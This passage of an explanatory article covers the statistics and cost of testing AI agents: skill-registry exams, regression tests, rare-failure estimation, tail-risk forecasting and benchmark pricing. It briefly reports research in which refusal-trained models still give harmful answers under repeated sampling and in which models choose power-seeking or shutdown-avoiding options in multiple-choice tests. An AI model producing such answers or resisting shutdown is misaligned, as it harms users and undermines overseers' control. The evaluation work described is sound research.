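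This protection means more testing even for honest authors, because the first exam also has to meet a stricter standard. For a typical helpful skill, an ideal betting test needs about 14 more variants than the 49 or so it would need otherwise. Once a registry has held about 50 exams, however, the control on false discoveries is nearly always stricter than the rule on resubmissions, so the resubmission rule adds almost no further testing.

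The registry must still recognise a resubmission. The researchers suggest comparing the author's key, the type of task and the text of the skill. An author could evade this check by returning under a new name. Statistics cannot prevent that, so a registry would need identity checks or a deposit that the author can lose.

### Evidence from benchmarks and live exams

Existing benchmarks have too few results per skill for such decisions. The public benchmark SkillsBench provides 18 comparisons for each of 87 skills, each using a different combination of scaffold and model. From these data, Chettupalli and Dingari estimated that the median helpful skill would need 56 variants to pass a single exam, or 135 with a correction for testing all 87.

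The correction raises the required stake from 20 to 20 × 87, or 1,740. But the stake of a good skill grows by multiplication, so reaching 1,740 takes only about two and a half times as many variants as reaching 20. Both estimates are probably too low, because the researchers selected skills that had appeared to help in the same data. They also treated results from different models as if they were variants of one task.

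With only 18 comparisons per skill, the procedure with false-discovery control admitted an average of 2.4 of the 87 skills. But a conventional analysis of the complete data, corrected for the number of skills, identified 21 that helped. When the researchers repeated that analysis on a random half of the model and scaffold combinations, 99% of the skills it selected also helped on the other half. The data are therefore sufficient for a single analysis, but not for a registry that decides on skills as they arrive.

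The researchers also tested their method with two real models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In one set of tasks, the agent had to analyse server logs that followed two unwritten company conventions. A skill that explained the conventions passed its exam with Haiku after 28 variants. The agent solved all 28 with the skill and none without it. A placebo text of similar length that did not explain the conventions failed after 209 variants, and five resubmissions of the placebo failed after 186 variants each. Each study cost less than $10 in model fees.

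Three skills by outside authors, for formatting references, news copy and descriptions of code changes, also passed with both models. Three published mathematics skills failed. The share of problems the models solved was 3 to 20 percentage points lower with each skill than without it.

Two results show that the exam measures whether a text raises the pass rate, but not why. A placebo with general advice on journalism passed the news-style exam, perhaps because it reminded the models of conventions they already knew. A skill containing deliberately wrong mathematical shortcuts raised Nemotron's pass rate by 5.7 points. Without the skill, the model's calculations were so long that it ran out of space in 35% of its answers, compared with only 1% when it had the skill. The exam for this skill reached its limit of 600 variants without a pass or a fail.

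A few dozen live exams are too few to confirm a false-admission rate of 5%, so the evidence for that rate comes from the mathematical argument and the simulations. The live studies do show that the method is affordable and can detect strong effects. A pass is also a poor measure of how much a skill helps, because exams stop when results look good, which makes the estimated improvement too high on average. For skills with a true improvement of five points, the estimate was 67% too high.

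Each exam leaves a record from which anyone can recompute the decision. The registry first logs a digital fingerprint of the skill. The examiner then commits to the rules and to a secret number, which the program later combines with a public random number generated after the commitment. The combined number determines the task variants, so neither the author nor the examiner can choose them to suit the skill. After the exam, the examiner reveals the secret number and publishes the trajectories. A checker can regenerate the variants, grade the answers again and replay the bets, which takes 0.05 seconds for 600 variants because no model has to run. When the researchers altered one grade in a record, the check failed. The record cannot prove that the trajectories came from the stated model, and an examiner could still leak the secret number to an author.

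### AgentAssay's test for regressions

Developers face the same statistical problems when they test for a regression, meaning an update that has made an agent worse. *AgentAssay* offers a method and software that report a regression only if the fall in the pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum δ, which the developer chooses. If there is no significant fall and the test had enough runs to detect one, the new version passes. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and a person decides whether to release the new version. This is better than treating every unclear result as a pass. The software also corrects for the number of test scenarios. Without this, a suite of 50 independent scenarios, each tested at 5% significance, would have about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

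However, the rule misses many of the regressions it is meant to catch. Suppose δ is 10 points and the true pass rate falls from 90% to 80%. The paper's formula requires 215 runs of each version to detect this with 90% power. But in about half of such tests, however many runs the developer makes, the observed fall will be less than 10 points and the verdict will be "inconclusive". The actual power is therefore about 50%. A developer can avoid this by setting the minimum observed fall well below the smallest regression that matters.

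To save runs, *AgentAssay* also uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. After each run, the test compares how well two hypotheses, such as pass rates of 80% and 90%, explain the results so far, and it stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. By the paper's formulas, this example takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is one of those two values. But the test compares the new version with a fixed threshold, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the old version's pass rate.

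The experiments in *AgentAssay* provide little evidence that its method detects regressions. The paper reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22, and that the reduction was almost identical in three areas of work. But every agent passed every run, and the test always stops at the same point after an unbroken series of passes. This explains the consistent reduction, which would not necessarily hold for agents that sometimes fail.

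The paper summarises each run as a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was. Its most striking claim is that a test based on these fingerprints had 86% power, compared with 0% for tests based on passes and failures. But the pass rate never fell, so the pass/fail tests had no regression to find. The description of the experiment also mentions no deliberate change to the agents, so some of the differences the fingerprints detected may have been false alarms. Even a real change in behaviour might be harmless, for instance if the refund agent started looking up the order before greeting the customer.

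A new version of an agent has no stored trajectories, so testing it requires new runs. The paper acknowledges this, although elsewhere it claims that the full version of the system needs no new runs because it analyses stored trajectories. It also recommends reusing the old version's trajectories, which halves the number of new runs. This is reasonable if the developer wants to know whether the agent has become worse, whatever the cause. But if the provider has changed the model since those trajectories were recorded, the comparison cannot show whether the developer's edit was responsible.

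The runs were also very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, whereas a coding agent can produce thousands. *AgentAssay* reports that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. These would show how often the fingerprints detect an agent that has become worse and how often they wrongly flag one that has not.

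## Why repeated runs cannot rule out rare failures

Suppose the refund agent sends money to a stranger's card in one run out of 10,000. A developer who makes 1,000 test runs has a 90% chance of never seeing this, but a service that makes a million runs a day would make this mistake about 100 times a day. By the zero-failure formula, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about three million to claim that the service will average less than one such failure a day.

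Language models have rare failures of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may have been harmless, because a language model judged them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge wrongly flagged answers less often, at least for Olmo.

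### How long a direct test takes

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight program that is allowed to fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, it would fail on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. If engineers ran 10,000 copies in parallel, they would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. To support the claim with 95% confidence, all the copies would have to run without a failure for about three times as long.

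Developers usually fix the failures they find, so the program improves during testing. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that continued testing and fixing brings diminishing returns. After 40 failures, one military control system's total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which is a particular worry with agents because a new sentence in the instructions may change what the agent does on any task.

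Adding a second agent to check the first does not avoid the need for long tests either. If each makes a mistake once in 1,000 runs, both will be wrong on the same run once in a million runs only if their mistakes are independent, and someone has to show that they are. Butler and Finelli consider program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two agents built on the same model seem even more likely to share mistakes.

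### When fast simulation is enough

There is an exception for systems that act seldom and are quick to test. If testing one input takes time R, the system receives K inputs per hour, a mission lasts t hours and the permitted chance of failure is P, the average wait for a failure during testing is:

test time = R × K × t / P

A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second. If a system receives only one a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli warn that this figure is optimistic. The tester cannot choose how often the system has to act, systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and checking each answer also takes time.

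Agents can sometimes fit this exception. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system, but a developer can run a thousand copies of an agent at once on rented computers. Suppose each simulated run takes two minutes, and the developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that a certain failure will happen less than once in ten years on average:

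| Real runs per day | Clean test runs needed | Time with 1,000 runs in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 million | 1.5 days |
| 10,000 | 110 million | 5 months |
| 1 million | 11 billion | 42 years |

A small shop could therefore finish the test over a weekend if it could afford the runs. The largest service could not finish in time, even with more computers, because it needs three times as many clean runs as it will make in the ten years. A test with the same computing capacity as the service would take 30 years.

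The simulation must also resemble real use. If the agent fails only when a customer pastes in an email containing someone else's card number, and no simulated customer does this, the test will miss the failure. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that testers could not use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between environments. This still seems to apply when testers use results from a mock shop to predict reliability in a real one.

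Detecting rare failures also requires a very accurate grader. If 100 of a million runs contain a failure and the grader wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, about nine out of ten alarms will be false. A script that compares the refunded card with the customer's profile avoids this problem, but it can detect only the kinds of failure that someone thought to define.

### What a clean record adds to prior belief

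A confidence bound does not give the probability that a system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that probability for a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). An observer's belief about λ before the test follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, a and b. The clean test changes b to b + t₀. Averaging e^(−λt) over the updated belief gives:

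chance of surviving another t hours = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

For an observer who initially treats all values of λ as equally likely, a is 1 and b is 0. The chance is then t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is exactly one half when t equals t₀. This observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without a failure before judging that it had an even chance of running for another billion without one. Counting runs instead of hours gives much the same result. After 1,000 clean runs, the refund agent has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 but only about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next million.

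An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have at least an even chance of surviving a million hours and has passed a 1,000-hour test without failing. An observer with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 would accept the system, but this observer already gave it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, which raised that chance only to 50%. By the same formula, the observer had given the system a 92% chance of passing the test, and dividing 46% by 92% gives 50%. A test can change an observer's belief only slightly if the observer already expects the system to pass.

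Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion that anyone who believes in such a system after the test must have believed in it before is slightly too strong. Another observer might give the system a 50% chance of failing within the first 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of surviving a million. After the clean test, this observer's estimate of the chance of surviving a million hours would rise from 25% to 50%, also matching the first observer's. Unlike the first observer, this one thinks bad systems usually fail early. That may be reasonable for a wrongly configured payment tool, which would cause trouble within the first few refunds. But the test cannot confirm it, because a system that fails on average once every 20,000 hours would also pass 95% of the time.

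A good track record can justify some prior belief that an agent is reliable, but usually not enough. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92%. Few vendors could show even ten successes, since each would have to be an agent already known to be extremely reliable.

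Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers could not assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate protection. For the refund agent, an enforced limit on which cards the tool accepts would serve the same purpose.

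### Self-driving cars as a test of the argument

Self-driving cars did eventually accumulate much of the exposure needed to test for rare failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that self-driving cars have at most this rate would take 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance of showing that their rate is 20% lower, they would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 500 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the same comparison would take 161 million miles. The report concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

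Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

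These differences are far too large to be due to chance. In the most serious category, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Gaps this large take much less driving to establish than the 20% improvement in RAND's example. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also reports an independent study in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

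Waymo acknowledges that deaths alone are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the minimum they calculated. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower after about 580 million miles.

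The comparison also leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo pools results from many software versions because there would be too little data on each one alone. The figures are therefore good evidence of the fleet's past performance, but anyone who applies them to a new version must assume that the update made nothing worse. Vendors who often update their agents will have the same problem. Their records may also be less complete, because US rules require Waymo to report its crashes, while an agent's error, such as a refund to the wrong card, may go unnoticed.

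Waymo does not rely on accumulated mileage to approve each new version. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These situations arise very rarely in ordinary driving.

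### Searching for failures

The main reply to the arguments from 1993 is that testers do not have to sample at random, as Waymo's simulated crashes illustrate. Someone testing the refund agent can write messages designed to mislead it, or have another model write thousands and keep improving the most promising ones. A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that the agent never sends money to a stranger.

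But a search does not show how often the failure will happen, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that a search may find failures too unlikely ever to occur in practice, or miss likely ones because it tried the wrong sort of input. How often ordinary customers trigger the failure matters less if some customers are hostile, since anyone who finds a message that causes it can keep sending that message.

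### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A request the model refused may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They estimate this chance for each request in a test set, then look at how it rises among the riskiest requests.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the group becomes ten times more selective, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold step. For the riskiest 0.01%, p would then be at least 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, and for the riskiest 0.001%, about 1 in 60. A service that receives 100,000 requests should expect one with about a 1 in 60 chance of success, even though no request in the test was nearly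 that risky. The researchers fit a straight line to −log(−log p) for the ten riskiest requests and extend it. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for many distributions.

They tested this with 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

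Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute without sampling. This would usually underestimate the risk from an agent, which can reach the same bad outcome by many routes. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per request and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

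The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of requests but have not shown this. Caution is warranted because, as Butler and Finelli argued, a statistical model that fits the failures common enough to observe may be wrong about much rarer ones. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but hostile users may change their approach once they see what the AI refuses.

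### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling is another way to measure a rare failure. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered refund agent sends money to a stranger in 50 of 500 runs, and each of those runs is 1,000 times more probable than with the original agent. Each failure then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original agent is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need 10,000 runs, on average, to see one failure.

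Angell and colleagues shifted their models' internal activity towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues instead altered the model's weights through training, which let them measure much rarer events. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, mostly defined by whether certain words appeared, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

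However, they used models with only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and estimating rare failures of an agent is probably harder. The correction for a run is the product of the corrections for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the altered model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more probable, it makes the whole run about 21,000 times more probable. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. And if the altered model seldom takes one of the routes to failure, the estimate may look stable but be much too low.

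Two other methods keep the original model and concentrate on runs that are heading for failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts samples to partial answers that look more likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the path to a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, the refund agent might skip the identity check in 1% of runs, accept a card number from the chat in 1% of those, and send the money in 1% of the remainder. The overall probability is one in a million, but a few hundred runs from each stage would give a rough estimate. Unlike the calculation for two independent checkers, this method does not assume independence, because it measures each stage only after the earlier ones have happened. It can still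 miss failures that take a different path.

All these estimation methods need access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents its model could use them only with the provider's help. The estimates can also vary greatly with the wording of the input. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was 1.3 in ten million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. They could use estimates for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%. But the same model wrote both groups, so the forecast may not hold for requests worded by real users.

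## What repeated runs cost and how the cost can be cut

A tester who cannot look inside the model has to pay for repeated runs instead. The bill for a behavioural test is roughly:

cost = tasks × runs per task × agent versions × cost per run + cost of writing the tasks

The cost per run includes model fees, the agent's environment, and grading. The total is this cost multiplied by the number of tasks, benchmark passes, and versions tested. Comparing two versions of a coding agent over nine passes of a 500-task benchmark takes 9,000 runs, so every extra ten cents per run adds $900.

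### Why a run costs more than an answer

Providers charge for each token the model reads (input) and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes (output). A quiz question needs one call to the model. An agent may make dozens of calls, and at each one the scaffold sends the whole conversation again. If every step adds a tokens, the model reads this many over n steps:

input tokens = a × n(n + 1) / 2

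If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens because it rereads the conversation at every step. After 100 steps it has read 10.1 million, about four times as many. The growth slows only when the conversation reaches the model's context limit and the scaffold has to shorten it. In the flight-delay experiments by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the coding agent pi, running on the model GLM-5.3 Flash, read 4.34 million tokens per run and wrote 58,000, not counting its reasoning.

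Each run also needs a fresh environment. Resetting a mock shop costs almost nothing, but some tasks need expensive hardware. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites MLE-bench, which gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. One pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which account for about $2,700 of the $5,500 total cost. Day-long runs also delay the result, although a tester with enough machines can do many runs at once.

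Grading can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, and running them once on the full set costs about $8,000 in model fees. Grading the results with the small model o3-mini adds $1,320, but grading with the larger o1 would cost about $16,600.

Tools may charge fees too. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents that investigate security incidents and can buy the ownership history of a web domain for $1.29. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $0.31 per run in total, so one purchase would cost about as much as four average runs. Their totals leave out servers, storage and the time people spend reviewing results.

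### Measured prices

The OpenHands Index is a public leaderboard that records what it costs to run recent models in one scaffold. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list its prices for one benchmark pass in June 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
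| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (issues with images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

A run on SWE-bench Verified costs between $1.43 and $1.87. The cheapest model on one benchmark can be the most expensive on another, so a tester cannot estimate the cost of running one benchmark from the cost of running another.

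The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers more agents, many of them older. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that HAL's 242 benchmark passes cost about $46,000, or $190 each on average. The median price of a pass ranged from $22 for the airline tasks of τ-bench to $276 for 300 web tasks, and the most expensive pass cost $2,829. Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, but the published prices cover only seven, whose medians total $790.

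Most of this money paid for a single run of each task. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per task would have raised the cost of HAL's original study from $40,000 to $320,000.

Published prices can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the cost of 333 HAL benchmark passes from their token logs. The typical published price matched the recalculated one, but at least one in twenty was too high by a factor of about five or more. The largest discrepancy was for a pass published at $489.29 and recalculated at $41.76. Its logs suggest that HAL had counted some tokens twice. Other prices were out of date because OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80%. A price is therefore hard to use without its date and the number of tokens.

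### The prompt cache

The prompt cache often has a larger effect on the bill than the choice of agent. When a scaffold resends a conversation, the provider may still have its computations for the earlier part and charge less for reading that part again. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the fee as:

fee = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O

I is the number of input tokens, of which R come from the cache and W are newly stored in it. O is the number of output tokens, and each p is the price per token of the corresponding kind. When a run is long, nearly all the input repeats earlier input, so R can be close to I.

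Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six coding agents on the same task with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, three times each. At list prices, an average run cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, 23 times as much. Even the cheapest Claude Code run cost 11 times as much as the most expensive pi run. The provider served 97% to 98% of pi's input from the cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's share of cached input, a Claude Code run would have cost $0.20, about a ninth of the actual cost. The rest of the difference comes from the larger number of tokens that Claude Code used.

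The cause is unclear. With the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same provider served 96% to 97% of Claude Code's input from the cache, so the problem seems to arise only with certain combinations of agent and model. A tester can detect it by checking what share of the input came from the cache in the first few runs. A test of 299 runs would cost $556 with the problem and $24 without it.

Costs also vary between identical runs. The agent Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 in its three runs. Across 25 pairings of agent and model, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest, so one pilot run is a poor basis for a budget.

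A spending cap on each run makes the bill more predictable, but the pass rate then measures how often agents succeed within that budget. Kassianik and colleagues gave agents 39 hacking challenges three times each, stopped any run that had spent $2.10, and counted it as a failure. This kept the bill for each model from going far above $246, and GPT-5.5 spent only $42. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of the challenges under this cap, but would have solved only 76.1% under a cap of $0.80. On the incident investigations, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Reports of capped tests should therefore state the cap alongside the pass rate.

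Their "cost per solved challenge" is misleading, however. The $1.16 for GPT-5.5 is the cost of all three repeats divided by the number of challenges solved in an average repeat. The cost per successful run was about $0.39.

### The price of one claim

Suppose the shop wants to claim with 95% confidence that its refund agent handles at least 99% of customers' requests correctly. By the zero-failure formula, it needs 299 clean runs, each on a different, randomly chosen task. The median run of a τ-bench airline task on HAL cost $0.44, which is a reasonable guess for a refund. The other figures in this bill are assumptions:

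| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 299 tasks | half an hour each at $60 an hour | $8,970 |
| Agent's model | 299 runs at $0.44 | $132 |
| Model that plays the customer | same price as the agent | $132 |
| Mock shop and grading script | almost no computation | under $10 |
| Total | | about $9,240 |

Almost all the money goes on writing tasks. Testing a second version on the same tasks would cost less than $300, but the shop could not use those tasks to support this claim if it had adjusted the agent to pass them. The shop may also spend the money and still be unable to make the claim, because even an agent with a true pass rate of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 299 runs.

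A developer who wants to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified can use existing tasks, but the comparison needs 9,000 runs, which cost $13,680 at the June 2026 price for GPT-5.5. Detecting a 1-point improvement would cost four times as much, or $54,720. Both figures assume that the score varies between benchmark passes as much as it did for the older models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

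### Longer tasks and cheaper tokens

As agents improve, testers need longer tasks, which cost more to write and run. The evaluation organisation METR has had this problem. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

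METR had to build longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Someone usually has to attempt each new task to show that it is possible and how long it takes. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. This implies a rate of more than $300 an hour. Even at $100 an hour, the work would cost $320,000. If the shop's 299 tasks were also this long, one human attempt at each would take about five working years.

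Falling prices offset some of this. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. A shop whose refund tasks stay the same can therefore expect each year's test runs to cost much less than the last.

The saving is smaller for someone testing the newest models. Cottier's figures describe older levels of performance, which cheaper models can soon match, while testers of frontier models pay the latest models' prices. If the tasks those models can do double in length every four months, and testers lengthen their tests at the same rate, the tests will be eight times as long after a year. If the number of tokens grows in proportion, the price per token has to fall eightfold a year just to keep the cost of a run constant. HAL's median price for a SWE-bench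 task was $3.26, compared with $1.43 to $1.87 on the OpenHands Index in June 2026. This suggests that prices for the same kind of task have fallen, though the models, scaffolds and selection of tasks also differ. Cheaper tokens do not reduce the cost of human labour for writing and checking tasks.

### Predicting the result of an unfinished run

Stopping a run when its result seems clear can save money. Shi and colleagues describe a coding agent that fixed a one-line error at step 23 and then kept testing for 22 more steps. Stopping at step 23 would have saved about half the steps and, if the conversation grew evenly, about three quarters of the input tokens, because the agent rereads the most text in the later steps.

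Their program, EarlyEval, learns from other agents' stored trajectories on the same benchmark. After each step, it uses signs such as repeated edits, error messages and test results to estimate the probability that the run will pass and the probability that it will fail. When either exceeds a threshold, the program stops the run and records the predicted result. The estimates take less than a thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor, so they add almost nothing to the cost of a run.

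The researchers tested EarlyEval on over 21,000 trajectories from three benchmarks, each time predicting the results of an agent that they had left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the threshold had a large effect:

| Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 0.90 | 43% | 55% | 2.3 points |
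| 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| 0.97 | 17% | 22% | 0.6 points |

At a threshold of 0.95, the program stopped 35% of the runs, and 95% of its predictions were correct. If fees fell in proportion to token use, this would save about $230 on a $760 benchmark pass. The saving may be smaller because many of the avoided input tokens would have been cached and billed at a discount.

Early stopping hardly changed the ranking of the 16 agents. But errors of one or two points can matter when comparing two versions, because they differ between agents and do not average out over more runs. On SWE-bench Verified, early stopping lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.2. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for routine development, but full runs for any score that a developer publishes.

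Failures were easier to predict than successes. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, up to 39% of predicted successes were wrong at the lowest threshold when the agent's scaffold was new to the program. The method also needs many stored trajectories from the same benchmark, which a team with its own new tasks will not have.

### Running only the informative tasks

Another way to cut the cost is to leave out tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails, because their results hardly help to rank the agents. In the statistical model that Ndzomga uses, the information a task provides about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. This is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.05 at p = 95%.

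Ndzomga therefore keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. It would save a median of about $447 for an agent tested on the six benchmarks with price data. The rank correlation with the full results (1 means an identical order) was 0.90 or higher in nearly all tests, including those on new scaffolds.

Agents can be ranked in the wrong order even when the rank correlation is high. With new scaffolds, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about one in ten pairs of agents in the wrong order. Most of these pairs probably had similar scores, which makes them the hardest for a buyer to choose between. On some benchmarks, random selection did nearly as well on average, but a single random selection could do much worse. On HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench, the rank correlation for random selection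 averaged 0.90 but fell to 0.70 in the worst case.

The method needs about 5 to 15 full benchmark passes by other agents before it becomes reliable. It is also unsuitable for benchmarks with few tasks of medium difficulty, such as SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks qualified. Hugging Face notes that researchers have cut the cost of benchmarks with single answers by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. They have cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because these have fewer tasks and each task still needs a full run.

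A selection of tasks that works for ranking can give a poor estimate of cost. Srinivasan and Menzies found that attempts at the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty tasks. Leaving out the hard tasks understated the typical cost of a full benchmark pass by 20%.

### Stopping once the decision is clear

A tester can also run the tasks in stages and stop when one agent is clearly ahead. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed results from public benchmarks, revealing the tasks in many different orders. At each stage, Huang resampled the results many times. The decision rule allowed a conclusion only if at most 5% of the resamples contradicted it and the tasks so far covered every group, such as each software project, in roughly the right proportions.

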